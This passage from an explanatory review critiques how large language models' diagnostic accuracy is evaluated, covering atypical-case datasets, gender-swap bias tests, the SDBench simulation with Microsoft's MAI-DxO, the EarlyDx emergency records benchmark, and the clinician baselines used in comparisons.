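In the study by Shikino and colleagues, two physicians graded the cases from 1 (closest to typical) to 4 (most atypical). GPT-4's top five included the diagnosis in 5 of 6 cases at grade 1, 4 of 9 at grade 2, 1 of 4 at grade 3 and 1 of 6 at grade 4, according to the paper's case-by-case list. (A summary table in the paper has 4 of 6 for grade 1, apparently because it omits an HIV case that GPT-4 ranked fifth.) The paper reports a significant difference between the two milder and the two more atypical grades (P = 0.048), but Fisher's exact test, the usual choice for numbers this small, gives about 0.10. It is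 plausible that GPT-4 does worse as cases become more atypical, but the study doesn't establish this.

Editors choose such cases because they are unusual, and here they also chose cases that doctors had initially misdiagnosed. This selection makes the doctors' initial accuracy zero, so GPT-4's 44% can't show that it would do better than doctors on atypical patients in general.

Larger collections often mix different kinds of difficult cases. *CUPCase* (Perets, Ben Shoham and colleagues, 2025) assembled 3,562 case reports covering rare diseases, uncommon presentations of common diseases and unexpected responses to treatment. GPT-4o answered 87.9% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but it could have done much worse on atypical heart attacks without changing that average much.

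### Altering a typical case

As with any edited vignette, the answer key may no longer be correct. If a writer removes the chest pain from a heart attack vignette and leaves only nausea, a model that suggests a stomach infection loses a mark even though it read the case correctly.

Cases that differ only slightly from the typical presentation can be too easy to be a useful test. *Comparative analysis of large language models in clinical diagnosis* (Dinc, Bardak and colleagues, 2025) used 60 new cases of common conditions, which doctors in training wrote with subtle departures from the textbook. Claude 3.7 Sonnet named the correct diagnosis in 98.3% of them from the history and examination, and in all of them once it had basic test results.

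GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model than GPT-4, also scored above 80% on these cases when given test results, so the high scores don't show progress since Shikino's study. The cases must have been much easier than the Japanese ones. One patient with COVID-19, for example, had a negative rapid test at first, which doctors know can happen. The scoring was also lenient, since an LLM judge accepted closely related diagnoses. The study had no textbook version of each case for comparison, so it can't show whether the atypical features made diagnosis any harder.

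Another kind of edit changes the correct diagnosis. For example, a vignette about a man with crushing chest pain might be edited so that the pain eases when he leans forward. That points towards pericarditis, and a model that still puts a heart attack first may have overlooked the new detail. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes 5,383 pairs of original and edited vignettes of this kind. Among the pairs whose original version each model diagnosed correctly, GPT-5 gave the same diagnosis for the edited version in 52%, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 61% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 43%.

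Those figures may be less alarming than they look, because GPT-5 got only 54% of the original cases right. Chen and colleagues had kept only cases in which the source dataset's probabilities for the correct diagnosis and its closest rival were within half a percentage point of each other, so the originals were close calls rather than textbook presentations. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 pairs and approved 96.1%, but approving a proposed diagnosis is easier than thinking of it. No clinicians diagnosed the cases themselves, so a good doctor's error rate on them is unknown.

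*MamaBench* (2026) applies the same idea to maternal and child health, but experts wrote each pair instead of a language model. Paired cases are a useful check on tests of atypical presentations. A model that suggested a heart attack for every patient with nausea would do well on the case of the woman in the emergency department, but it would fail once the case was edited to point to another disease.

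### Changing only who the patient is

In *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms*, Krieger, Hameed and colleagues (2025) swapped the patient's gender in 50 real hospital notes. They asked GPT-4o for ten diagnoses, 100 times for each version. The position of the correct diagnosis differed significantly between versions in 11 notes. It was lower on the list for women in eight of these and higher in three.

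Most of the shifts were small. In one heart attack case, the correct diagnosis had an average rank of 10.91 when the patient was a woman and 10.47 when the patient was a man. An average above ten on a ten-item list is possible only if the researchers ranked missing diagnoses 11th or lower. GPT-4o must therefore have missed this heart attack in most runs for both sexes, which is a far bigger problem than the difference between them.

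The largest gap was for abdominal aortic aneurysm, a swelling of the body's main artery, which had an average position of 9.11 for the woman and 6.23 for the man. The disease is much more common in men, so part of the gap may reflect sound reasoning. Age can legitimately matter too, since the absence of chest pain is weaker evidence against a heart attack at 78 than at 40. Ethnicity is a cleaner test because the cardiology societies found no consistent differences in heart attack symptoms between ethnic groups that would help with diagnosis. Changing only the stated ethnicity should therefore rarely change where a heart attack ranks.

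Auger and Scott report a larger difference between the sexes. For headache emergencies, GPT-5.2 recommended routine follow-up or self-care for 23.5% of female patients and 7.3% of male patients. These percentages are consistent with 19 of 81 women and 4 of 55 men. The women and men were different simulated patients, so the women may have had more of the conditions whose urgency GPT-5.2 underestimates, or less complete histories. Changing only the patient's sex in each transcript would show how much of the gap remains.

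### Finding missed diagnoses in records

Hospital records include atypical patients whom no journal editor selected. A researcher could, for example, find patients who were sent home with a diagnosis of stomach infection and were diagnosed with a heart attack two days later, then give a model the notes from the first visit.

The misdiagnosis enters the record only if someone later finds it. If the woman with nausea recovers at home, or dies there without an autopsy, her chart will still list a stomach infection. Researchers can find only the patients who came back, probably with clearer symptoms, to a hospital that ran the right test.

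Doctors also miss some typical presentations and correctly diagnose some atypical ones. Harada and colleagues include a Hungarian study of 97 heart attack patients, in which 50% of those with a diagnostic error had a presentation the study defined as atypical, compared with 15% of those without an error.

A better sample would include every patient who had a confirmed heart attack without chest pain, whether or not the first doctor missed the diagnosis. This would avoid biasing the sample against doctors.

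### Pairing typical and atypical versions

Doctors also do worse when the usual signs are missing. Harada and colleagues summarise a 2025 experiment in which none of the physicians misdiagnosed a typical stroke, but 35% misdiagnosed one with mild symptoms. Evaluations therefore need to compare a model's performance on atypical cases with its performance on typical ones, and with clinicians' performance on both.

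In a paired design, researchers write a typical and an atypical version of each case, keeping the disease, the length and as many other details as possible the same. The model answers each version in a new chat. Each clinician sees only one version of any case, assigned at random, because the first would give away the second. Suppose the results are as follows:

| | Typical version | Atypical version | Drop |
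|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Clinicians | 80% | 45% | 35 points |

Removing the chest pain made the cases harder for both the model and the clinicians. The model's score fell from 90% to 60%, and the clinicians' fell slightly more, from 80% to 45%. Without the clinicians' scores, the model's drop could suggest that it relies on textbook patterns and breaks down without them. That drop would be good evidence of a special weakness in the model if the clinicians had fallen only to 75%.

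The 5-point difference between the drops doesn't show that the model copes better, either. The model's odds of a correct answer fell sixfold, from 9:1 to 1.5:1, while the clinicians' odds fell about fivefold. The difference could also be due to chance. If there were 100 pairs, and the model went from right to wrong on 35 and from wrong to right on 5, the 95% interval around its 30-point drop would be about ±11 points.

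Existing studies have parts of this design. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025) compares models on 100 typical and 100 atypical medical images, and finds a gap that persisted over five runs and did not shrink with more reasoning, but it concerns anatomy in images rather than lists of diagnoses. In *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's suggestions covered 76.1% of the useful diagnoses in 67 hard gastrointestinal cases, compared with 45.5% for gastroenterologists using search engines or other traditional resources. The study included no ordinary cases, so it can't show whether the model's lead was larger or smaller on those. Contemporary Pediatrics (2026) describes a study that gave 25 rare and 25 common cases to four models and 78 clinicians. This provides the four groups of scores needed, for models and clinicians on each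 type of case, but the rare and common cases involve different diseases, so they may differ in many ways besides rarity.

### Which answer should count as correct

Suppose that of 100 patients with the 78-year-old woman's symptoms, 60 have a stomach infection and three are having a heart attack. A careful clinician would rank the infection first because it is much more likely, but would also list the heart attack and order an electrocardiogram and a blood test to check for it.

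If a test includes only patients with atypical heart attacks, top-1 accuracy gives full marks to a model that ranks heart attack first for every patient, and no marks to one that lists it below a stomach infection. Cannot-miss scoring, which gives credit for including a dangerous diagnosis anywhere on the list, would credit the second model. The test would still need patients who do have stomach infections to show that the first model overdiagnoses heart attacks.

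Alternatively, clinicians who don't know the outcome can list the diagnoses that the evidence supports, and the model can be marked against their list. This is fairer when an edit has removed too much from the case. But the clinicians may make the same mistakes the test is meant to detect. If doctors tend to overlook heart attacks in women without chest pain, these clinicians may leave heart attack off their list, and a model that also omits it will get full marks.

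It makes sense to report a model's scores against both the true disease and the clinicians' list. The first shows how many such patients the model would miss, and the second shows whether its conclusions were reasonable given the information it had. Where the two differ, records of everyone who arrived with those symptoms, not just those who had heart attacks, could show how often a heart attack was the cause. If it was the cause in 3% of them, it belongs on the list even if no clinician on the panel included it.

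## Simulated encounters and real patient records

The woman with chest pain mentioned her fourteen-hour flight, but many patients wouldn't, because a flight three days ago seems unrelated to a sore chest. In that case, a doctor would have to ask about travel, examine her calves, and decide whether a lung scan was worth the cost and radiation. A complete case summary already contains the flight, the swollen calf and the scan result, so a model that reads it benefits from those decisions without making them. With a real patient, the same model might never ask about travel, or might order many useless tests first. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes giving a model all the information at once as typical of medical AI.

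In a simulated encounter, the model chooses which questions to ask and which tests to order, but software supplies the answers. Hospital records describe real patients, whose doctors have already made those choices.

### How SDBench works

Nori and colleagues built SDBench from 304 consecutive CPCs published between 2017 and 2025. Each case opens with two or three sentences. One opening says that a 29-year-old woman came to hospital with a sore throat and with swelling and bleeding around a tonsil, and that antibiotics had not helped. The diagnostician, which can be a model or a doctor, then has three options:

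1. Ask questions about the patient's history or examination.
2. Order specific tests.
3. Commit to a single diagnosis, which ends the case.

A second language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, acts as the gatekeeper. It has the whole published case, including the final diagnosis, and physicians wrote its rules. It gives the result when asked for a specific test, such as a chest CT with contrast, but refuses vague requests such as "blood work". It doesn't interpret results, and it reveals a finding that would by itself prove the diagnosis only when asked for the exact test that would show it.

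In pilot runs, doctors and models often asked for information that the published case didn't include. At first the gatekeeper replied that the result was not available, which hinted that the patient's own doctors had not looked for it and discouraged reasonable lines of inquiry. The gatekeeper now invents a result that fits the rest of the case and doesn't tell the diagnostician that it is invented.

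SDBench also estimates the cost of reaching each diagnosis. A visit costs $300 and covers any number of questions until the diagnostician orders a test. Software converts each test into a US billing code and looks up its price in a large health system's 2023 price list. Without prices, a diagnostician would have no reason to limit testing. An LLM judge grades the final diagnosis.

### What o3 and MAI-DxO scored

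Microsoft's MAI-DxO is software that makes one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, and another picks up to three tests that would best tell them apart. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth looks for cheaper ways to get the same information, and the last checks that the requests are valid. After a debate, the panel asks questions, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis.

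The 2025 results on all 304 cases were as follows:

| System | Correct diagnosis | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, on a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Without a budget, the panel cost 40% less than o3 alone, a statistically significant difference. It also solved about ten more cases, but that gain was not statistically significant. With a budget, it cost about 70% less than o3 alone and was no less accurate. Weaker models gained more accuracy from the panel, and the average gain across all the models tested was 11 percentage points.

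One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitiser. Used alone, o3 suggested a possible reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and an EEG, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The MAI-DxO panel included toxic substances within the hospital among the possible causes from the start, and its questions covered hand sanitiser before it ordered any tests. The patient admitted drinking it, a blood test confirmed this, and the total cost was $795.

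However, some of the savings may come from how o3 alone was prompted. It was told to ask enough questions and order enough tests to reach a diagnosis, but its instructions didn't mention cost. Adding a sentence asking o3 to avoid unnecessary tests might have closed part of the gap. Nori and colleagues don't report testing this, so it's unclear how much of the saving required a panel.

Price is also an incomplete measure of a test's burden on the patient. A biopsy can cause bleeding, and a patient with a torn aorta may not have time for a slow test. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that a practical system would have to consider risk, discomfort and delay.

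### The October 2026 version

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the final version, published in *Science*. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the 304 CPCs and 80% of a new set of more typical emergency cases. A version tuned for low cost scored 81% on the CPCs.

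IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, adds that GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 produced the best results, and that much of the improvement was due to the underlying models rather than Microsoft's panel. Yet 83% is within the range that o3 already reached with MAI-DxO in 2025. Differences in set-up could hide some progress between the two versions. The highest achievable score on SDBench may also be well below 100%, because some reference diagnoses are hard to reach and the judge occasionally rejects a correct answer.

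Nori and colleagues had pointed out that CPCs lack everyday problems, and the emergency cases address this weakness. A score of 80% suggests that MAI-DxO doesn't depend on rare diseases to do well. The score doesn't give a false-alarm rate, because it doesn't show what MAI-DxO named in the other 20% of cases. Some of those errors may have been harmless, and others may have led to dangerous treatment.

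MAI-DxO did slightly worse on ordinary cases than on CPCs, which one might expect to be harder. This may be because the ordinary cases come from MIMIC-IV-ED, the emergency part of the MIMIC-IV hospital database. Emergency records are much shorter than CPCs and often end in a less certain diagnosis. If the gatekeeper worked as it did in 2025, it probably had to invent a larger share of the findings.

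### A diagnosis built on invented findings

Nori and colleagues reproduce one full encounter and label each answer as real or invented. The opening described a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness, swelling, and thickened tissue behind her abdominal organs and around her heart and blood vessels. The thickened tissue is a scan result, so the diagnostician was given a major clue without having to look for it.

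After fifteen questions, MAI-DxO had three candidate diagnoses. It ranked IgG4-related disease first, an immune disorder that causes swelling and scarring in many organs. Erdheim–Chester disease, in which immune cells called histiocytes build up in the tissues, was second, and lymphoma was third. MAI-DxO then ordered a blood test for IgG4. The gatekeeper invented a normal result, and Erdheim–Chester disease moved to the top.

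MAI-DxO next ordered a biopsy, X-rays of the leg bones and a test for a mutation in the BRAF gene. The gatekeeper invented the biopsy report and the X-ray findings, and both showed classic features of Erdheim–Chester disease. Only the positive BRAF result came from the published case. MAI-DxO's final diagnosis of Erdheim–Chester disease was correct.

The BRAF result was strong evidence, so MAI-DxO might have reached the correct diagnosis without the invented findings. But an invented number moved that diagnosis into first place. Some patients with IgG4-related disease have normal blood levels of IgG4, and some people without the disease have high levels.

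The general problem is that the gatekeeper has the final diagnosis and tries to report the most likely test result, which is nearly always the typical one. Suppose a test detects a disease in 80% of the patients who have it. In a clinic, one in five of them would get a false negative, and the doctor might drop the right diagnosis, but almost none would get one in the simulation.

False positives disappear too. Suppose a diagnostician orders five tests for diseases that the patient doesn't have, and each test gives a false positive 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one misleading result in a clinic is

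1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41

In the simulation it could be close to zero. Invented findings therefore probably make the cases easier, especially for a diagnostician that orders many tests missing from the published case. They could also make some cases harder, for example if the gatekeeper invents a normal result for a test that would have revealed an abnormality in the real patient.

### Checking the gatekeeper

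A panel of physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's responses, both real and invented, for clues that gave away the diagnosis, findings nobody had requested, and interpretations that went beyond the result. They flagged eight but concluded after discussion that none gave away the diagnosis.

That is a low error rate per response, but an encounter contains many responses. The doctors who tried SDBench averaged about 14 questions and tests per case. If each response covered one request and errors were independent, the share of encounters with at least one flagged response would be

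1 − (1 − 8/508)¹⁴ = 0.20

or one in five. For actual leaks, zero in 508 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6% per response, or 8% per encounter. Most flagged responses probably made no difference to the diagnosis, so leaks of this kind can't account for a score of around 80%.

The review was less able to detect results that were too typical. An invented biopsy report that fits the final diagnosis perfectly would look appropriate to a reviewer, who could not check it against a real one because the patient never had a biopsy.

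Researchers could measure the effect by having a gatekeeper that has not seen the final diagnosis invent the missing results, then seeing how far accuracy falls. They could also give the gatekeeper a plausible but wrong diagnosis for some cases. If the diagnostician then chose that diagnosis despite the real findings, the invented results would clearly be influencing its answer.

The simulated patient also gives more technical answers than a real patient would. When MAI-DxO asked the 63-year-old woman whether she'd had any scans, the reply included "extensive hypointense soft-tissue thickening in the retroperitoneal space". Nori and colleagues describe the gatekeeper as an oracle, not as a patient. The reply was also free, because the pricing rules don't charge for questions, whereas a diagnostician that ordered the same scans would have paid for each one.

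### Requests answered from real charts

The earlier study *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models in clinical decision-making* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) avoided invented findings by using the hospital charts of 2,400 patients from MIMIC-IV, who each had one of four common abdominal conditions, such as appendicitis. The models had to request examinations and tests before making a diagnosis, and the results came from the charts. The models were less accurate than doctors, often failed to request the examinations that guidelines recommend, and were sensitive to the order of the information.

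All of the models were based on Llama 2, from 2023, so these results are weak evidence about current models. Better models would still be limited by the design, because a chart contains only the tests that the patient's own doctors ordered. A model that requests a different test gets no result, so the evaluation can't show that its choice was better than theirs.

### 76 emergency patients

Brodeur and colleagues took a random sample of 76 patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and divided each record at three points: triage, the emergency doctor's first evaluation, and admission to a ward or intensive care. At each point, o1, GPT-4o and two senior physicians listed up to five diagnoses from the text available so far. The models could not request more information. Two other senior physicians graded the lists without knowing who or what had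 written them.

The table shows how often each list included the exact diagnosis or something very close. The numbers of patients follow from the published percentages.

| | Triage | First evaluation | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 67.1% (51) | 72.4% (55) | 81.6% (62) |
| Physician 1 | 55.3% (42) | 61.8% (47) | 78.9% (60) |
| Physician 2 | 50.0% (38) | 52.6% (40) | 69.7% (53) |

o1 was ahead throughout, and the paper reports significant differences at the first two points. At admission its lead over Physician 1 was only two patients, which a different pair of graders might have erased. The sample is also small. For o1's 67.1% at triage, the 95% interval runs from about 56% to 77%.

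Brodeur and colleagues say that the gap between o1 and the physicians was widest at triage, where information is scarcest and the need for a correct decision is most urgent. The figures only weakly support this. From triage to the first evaluation, o1's lead over Physician 1 shrank from nine patients to eight, while its lead over Physician 2 grew from 13 to 15. More accurately, o1 kept a steady lead through these two points, and the physicians gained ground by admission.

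They may have gained ground partly because a record at admission normally includes the emergency doctor's own view of what is wrong, which any careful reader can adopt. The triage score, though lower, is therefore a better test of diagnosis than the admission score.

The experiment's great advantage over CPCs is that no editor chose the patients and nobody tidied their notes. Real notes also contain old information whose importance may not be obvious. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a patient with a clot in the lungs who improved and then got worse. The medical team suspected the medication wasn't working. The model found a history of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart, and correctly suggested that this explained the decline. A vignette writer would probably leave out the lupus or make it too prominent.

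### When the notes contain the answer

A patient's record might read "pleuritic chest pain after long flight, concern for PE, CT ordered". A model that then lists pulmonary embolism (PE) first may have worked out the diagnosis or copied it from the record. Even without "concern for PE", the CT order reveals what the doctor suspected.

Li and colleagues tried to separate these two possibilities in EarlyDx, which covers 154,834 emergency visits in MIMIC-IV that ended in admission. Models get the record up to the time of admission and must list the diagnoses in their own words. The reference diagnoses are those recorded for the emergency visit, not those at discharge, which may depend on weeks of further tests.

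Even so, many of the recorded diagnoses could not have been made at the time. Another language model checked all 242,729 of them against the record as it stood at admission. It found direct evidence for 32.7%, indirect evidence for 37.0%, and none for 30.4%. The main score counts only the diagnoses with direct evidence. Four clinicians rechecked 1,000 visits, and at least three of them agreed with the model's classification in 76% of cases.

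One patient in the paper, a 60-year-old man, had a subarachnoid haemorrhage (SAH), or bleeding around the brain. His main complaint was recorded as "SAH, Transfer", because another hospital had apparently already made the diagnosis. The diagnosis also appeared in his head scan report, and a model gets full credit for repeating it.

For 43% of the diagnoses with direct evidence, the record already contained the name of the condition or every important word of it. Without extra training, models found 37% to 65% of these, but only 3% to 31% of those they had to infer. A clinician who read a sample of the same records did about equally well on both (45% and 48%). Li and colleagues conclude that the models mostly extract diagnoses instead of inferring them.

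These figures don't fit the paper's main results, however. A model that found 65% of the stated diagnoses and 31% of the others would find

0.43 × 65% + 0.57 × 31% = 46%

of them overall, yet the main results give GPT-5.5 77% and Claude Opus 4.8 83%. The two analyses must have counted matches differently. A stricter rule for the first analysis could itself produce a gap, because a model is more likely to use the reference wording when that wording is in the record. The clinician's scores count against this explanation, since the same rule should have affected them too. The models probably do rely on stated diagnoses to some extent, but 31% is a doubtful estimate of how well they infer.

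### When a short list is the answer key

The main score in EarlyDx, F1, combines recall (the share of the reference diagnoses that the model found) with precision (the share of the model's diagnoses that were in the reference) as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Diagnoses listed per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.40 | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.28 | 5.8 |
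| Qwen3.5-4B, trained on EarlyDx | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 1.2 |
| Clinician, on 1,000 visits | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 2.6 |

The reference diagnoses come from billing, so there are only about 1.4 per visit. If a doctor considered a heart attack, tested for it and ruled it out, the bill doesn't list it. Claude Opus 4.8 listed 5.8 diagnoses per visit, so even if it had found every reference diagnosis, its precision could not have exceeded 1.4/5.8, or about 0.25. The clinician also lost marks for listing more conditions than the hospital billed for, even though doctors are supposed to do so in a differential.

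The small model Qwen3.5-4B had the highest F1 after training on 113,814 visits from the same database. This doesn't make it the best diagnostician in the table, because it partly learned how many diagnoses the hospital usually records. But it also learned more than that, since its F1 fell to 0.34 when it received only the patient's basic details and main complaint.

Li and colleagues also looked at six conditions in which delay is dangerous, including heart attack, stroke and pulmonary embolism. The clinician caught 78% of them, and 44% of the clinician's warnings matched the record. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 85%, but only about a quarter of its warnings matched. It warned of such a condition in 46 of 200 visits, while the record listed one in 14. It apparently caught 12 of those 14, which is compatible with a true rate from 57% to 98%, so it may be no better than the clinician at catching these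 conditions. The evidence that it has a higher rate of false alarms is stronger, although some of those alarms may have been sensible warnings about conditions that later tests ruled out.

### Diseases nobody tested for

A patient's record can confirm a diagnosis only if someone found the disease. Suppose 40 of 1,000 patients with chest pain have a clot in the lungs. Their doctors scan 30 of the 40 and find the clots, but send the other ten home with a diagnosis of strained muscle. If a model correctly identified all 40 clots, ten of its correct diagnoses would count as false alarms, and its precision would be 75%. A model that identified only the 30 clots the doctors found would have a precision of 100%, even though it missed ten clots.

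The timing of entries also distorts the evaluation. Blood results were available to the models in only 16% of EarlyDx visits, because the database usually dates them at or after admission. By admission, the median patient had spent over four and a half hours in the department, so the doctors may well have had results that the models didn't. EarlyDx can also give the models information too early, because it includes scans taken before admission even if their reports came later. When Li and colleagues allowed only reports and results that staff could already have read, the trained Qwen model's F1 fell modestly, from 0.546 to 0.512.

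Text also leaves out much of what a doctor learns by being in the room. A nurse may write "short of breath" both for a woman who is chatting to her daughter and for one who can't finish a sentence. Brodeur and colleagues tested doctors and models only on text, without sights, sounds or medical images. Li and colleagues suggest that a patient's appearance and breathing often allow a doctor to shorten the list of possible diagnoses. The physicians in both studies therefore worked without some of their usual evidence, and a model given the same text in a hospital would also lack that evidence unless it could see and hear the patient.

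### What a prospective study can add

In a prospective study, the model must record its list of possible diagnoses before anyone knows the final diagnosis. Researchers can then follow every patient, including those the doctors sent home, and find clots that an ordinary record would miss. They can also see what patients tell the model from their own memory, without a gatekeeper that has perfect recall, and any test the model requests can have a real result.

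Studies of diagnostic accuracy in real care are at an early stage. In March 2026, Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam reported on a study of Google's AMIE, conducted with Beth Israel Deaconess, in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*. They present it as a step towards prospective assessment in real care, so it mainly tested whether such a system could work in a clinic.

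Microsoft plans a prospective study of MAI-DxO at the same hospital. Patients will interact with the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent evaluations. EconoTimes had reported no start date as of 24 October 2026. The comparison will show how often the assessments agree, but researchers will need follow-up or further tests to determine which was correct when they differ.

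Much of the evidence also comes from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess. It is the source of MIMIC-IV and supplied the patients for EarlyDx, the 2024 study of abdominal conditions, SDBench's emergency cases and the experiment on 76 patients. Both companies' prospective work is also based there. A model might do worse at hospitals where patients have different diseases, notes are shorter, or a scan takes three days to arrange.

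Future studies will also have to be much larger than 76 patients if they are to measure safety. Suppose a model catches 85% of dangerous conditions and researchers want to know this to within 5 percentage points. They would need about

1.96² × 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.05² = 196

patients with such conditions. In the 200 EarlyDx visits, 7% of patients had one, which would mean enrolling about 2,800 people. Those were all patients ill enough for admission. Among everyone who comes to an emergency department the share would be lower, and the study would have to be larger still.

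Researchers must also decide whether the treating doctors see the model's list. If they do, they may order tests because of it, and the study then measures the doctors and the model together. That is the right design for finding out whether patients benefit. *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (Kim, 2026) examines that question for a tool that checks clinicians' work in Nairobi. If the doctors don't see the list, the study can measure the model's accuracy alone. But the list may include a torn aorta that the doctors have missed, so the researchers would need to agree in advance when to tell them.

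## Comparing models with clinicians

Comparisons between models and clinicians involve three separate questions: whether the model is more accurate than a clinician working alone, whether a clinician is more accurate with the model than without it, and whether care improves.

Suppose doctors correctly diagnose 800 of 1,000 patients, and a model reading the same notes correctly diagnoses 850. The model is right about 120 of the 200 patients the doctors got wrong, and wrong about 70 of those they got right. If the doctors then see the model's answers, the result depends on which ones they accept:

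| Model's corrections accepted | Model's mistakes accepted | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 70 | 850 |
| 120 | 0 | 920 |
| 60 | 35 | 825 |
| 36 | 42 | 794 |

In the last row, the model is more accurate than the doctors, yet it made their diagnoses slightly worse. A model less accurate than the doctors could still help them if it was right about some of the patients they got wrong and they could tell which ones.

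More correct diagnoses don't guarantee better care either. In the third row, 25 more patients get the right diagnosis, but some of them would have got it the next day anyway, and others have a disease that clears up without treatment. A model could also improve care without changing any final diagnosis, for example by getting a patient with a torn aorta to surgery two hours sooner.

Most of the evidence concerns the first question. In Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026), David Reich, chief clinical officer of Mount Sinai Health System in New York, discussed the emergency experiment by Brodeur and colleagues. He called the technology quite accurate and "possibly ready for prime time", but said it was an open question how to introduce it in ways that improve care. EconoTimes notes that Microsoft's simulation did not establish patient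 outcomes.

### The doctors in SDBench

The clinician baseline can affect a comparison as much as the model does. In SDBench, where doctors and models request findings step by step, Nori and colleagues reported in 2025 that MAI-DxO was right in 79.9% of cases and doctors in 19.9%. This is how they obtained the second figure:

| Feature | SDBench in 2025 | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Specialty | 17 primary care doctors and 4 hospital generalists | Specialists know more of the rare diseases in their own field |
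| Experience | Median of 12 years, with the middle half from 6 to 24 | Inexperience is unlikely to explain the low score |
| Number of people | 21 doctors, who made 764 diagnoses on 56 cases | One weak doctor has little effect on the average |
| Time | No limit, but an average of 11.8 minutes per case | This is short for cases of such difficulty |
| Incentives | Doctors were to complete as many cases as possible | This may encourage speed over accuracy |
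| Reference materials | None | Doctors normally look things up |
| Team or individual | Individual | Doctors normally consult colleagues or refer hard cases |
| Response format | Typed chat, ending in one scored diagnosis | A good list with the wrong disease on top earns nothing |
| Concurrent or historical | Doctors and models used the same interface in one study | Changes in the test can't explain the gap |
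| Scoring | The same LLM judge for both | A single standard applies, though wording can reveal who wrote an answer |

The doctors asked an average of 6.6 questions and ordered 7.2 tests per case in 11.8 minutes, which allows about 51 seconds per request, including the time to read the reply and decide what to do next. In a hospital, they could think about a case overnight. They also didn't find out whether their diagnoses were right. A doctor with 36 cases to get through and no patient waiting for the answer may well settle for a guess.

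Doctors who spent more on tests tended to be more accurate, so some may have stopped too early. But on average the doctors spent $2,963 per case, more than the $2,396 spent by the version of MAI-DxO that scored 79.9%. The most accurate doctor scored 41%, below the 49.3% that GPT-4o scored without MAI-DxO.

The figure for MAI-DxO covers all 304 cases, while the doctors worked only on the 56 newest. The AI systems tended to do better on those 56, so the true gap was probably slightly larger than it looks.

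The number of doctors in a comparison hardly matters when the gap is 60 points, but it matters much more when the scores are close. In the emergency experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, the two physicians' scores at admission were nine points apart, and o1 scored less than three points above the better one. A different pair of physicians could therefore have reversed that result.

Some studies save money by reusing doctors' scores from an earlier experiment, as Brodeur and colleagues did with Berner's vignettes. This historical baseline is weaker than a concurrent one because the new graders may be stricter or more lenient than the original ones. Today's doctors may also use tools the earlier group didn't have.

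### What changed when doctors could look things up

Nori and colleagues wanted to measure what the doctors could do by themselves, so they barred them from using search engines, language models and other online medical sources. Their main concern was that the doctors could find the published cases. Some search engines also show AI-generated summaries, so a doctor's answer might have come partly from a language model.

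These are good reasons for the ban, but it made the comparison less realistic. The researchers acknowledge that doctors in practice can use search engines, textbooks, guidelines, colleagues and even language models. The ban also handicaps doctors more than models, which have already learned from a great deal of medical text in training. The 19.9% therefore measures how well generalists do from memory on extremely hard cases.

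The 2026 version added results with reference materials. *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, gives the CPC figures as 22% for doctors without references, 36% for doctors who could use textbooks and internet searches, and 83% for MAI-DxO.

References added 14 percentage points to the doctors' score, closing nearly a quarter of the 61-point gap. If different doctors worked under the two conditions, some of the improvement could be due to differences between the groups. Some could also come from doctors finding the published case, which is why searches were originally banned. If so, 36% would overstate how well the doctors could diagnose a new patient with the same resources.

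The choice of baseline strongly affects headlines. In 2025, Microsoft's researchers described MAI-DxO as four times as accurate as doctors. In 2026, Reuters reported that it was more than twice as accurate. The ratio fell even though MAI-DxO's score rose from about 80% to 83%, because the doctors' score rose from 20% to 36%. Ratios are unstable when the smaller number is this low, so the difference in percentage points is a better summary.

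On the more typical emergency cases, doctors scored 47% and MAI-DxO 80%, according to 박. The gap was 33 points, compared with 47 points on the less typical cases. The result on the more typical cases is more relevant to a hospital that wants to compare such a system with its own generalists, because these cases are closer to their normal work.

### Specialists and teams

Сизов (2026) points out in the Ukrainian report *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that specialists or teams usually handle cases this complex, whereas the doctors in the comparison were non-specialists working individually.

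Nori and colleagues ask whether diagnostic AI systems should compete with individual doctors or with whole hospital teams. They argue that no single doctor could master the full range of cases in clinicopathological conferences (CPCs). For example, a primary care doctor who suspects an unusual cancer is expected to think of some initial possibilities and refer the patient to an oncologist, who then arranges the advanced tests. The primary care doctor doesn't normally have to name the exact tumour.

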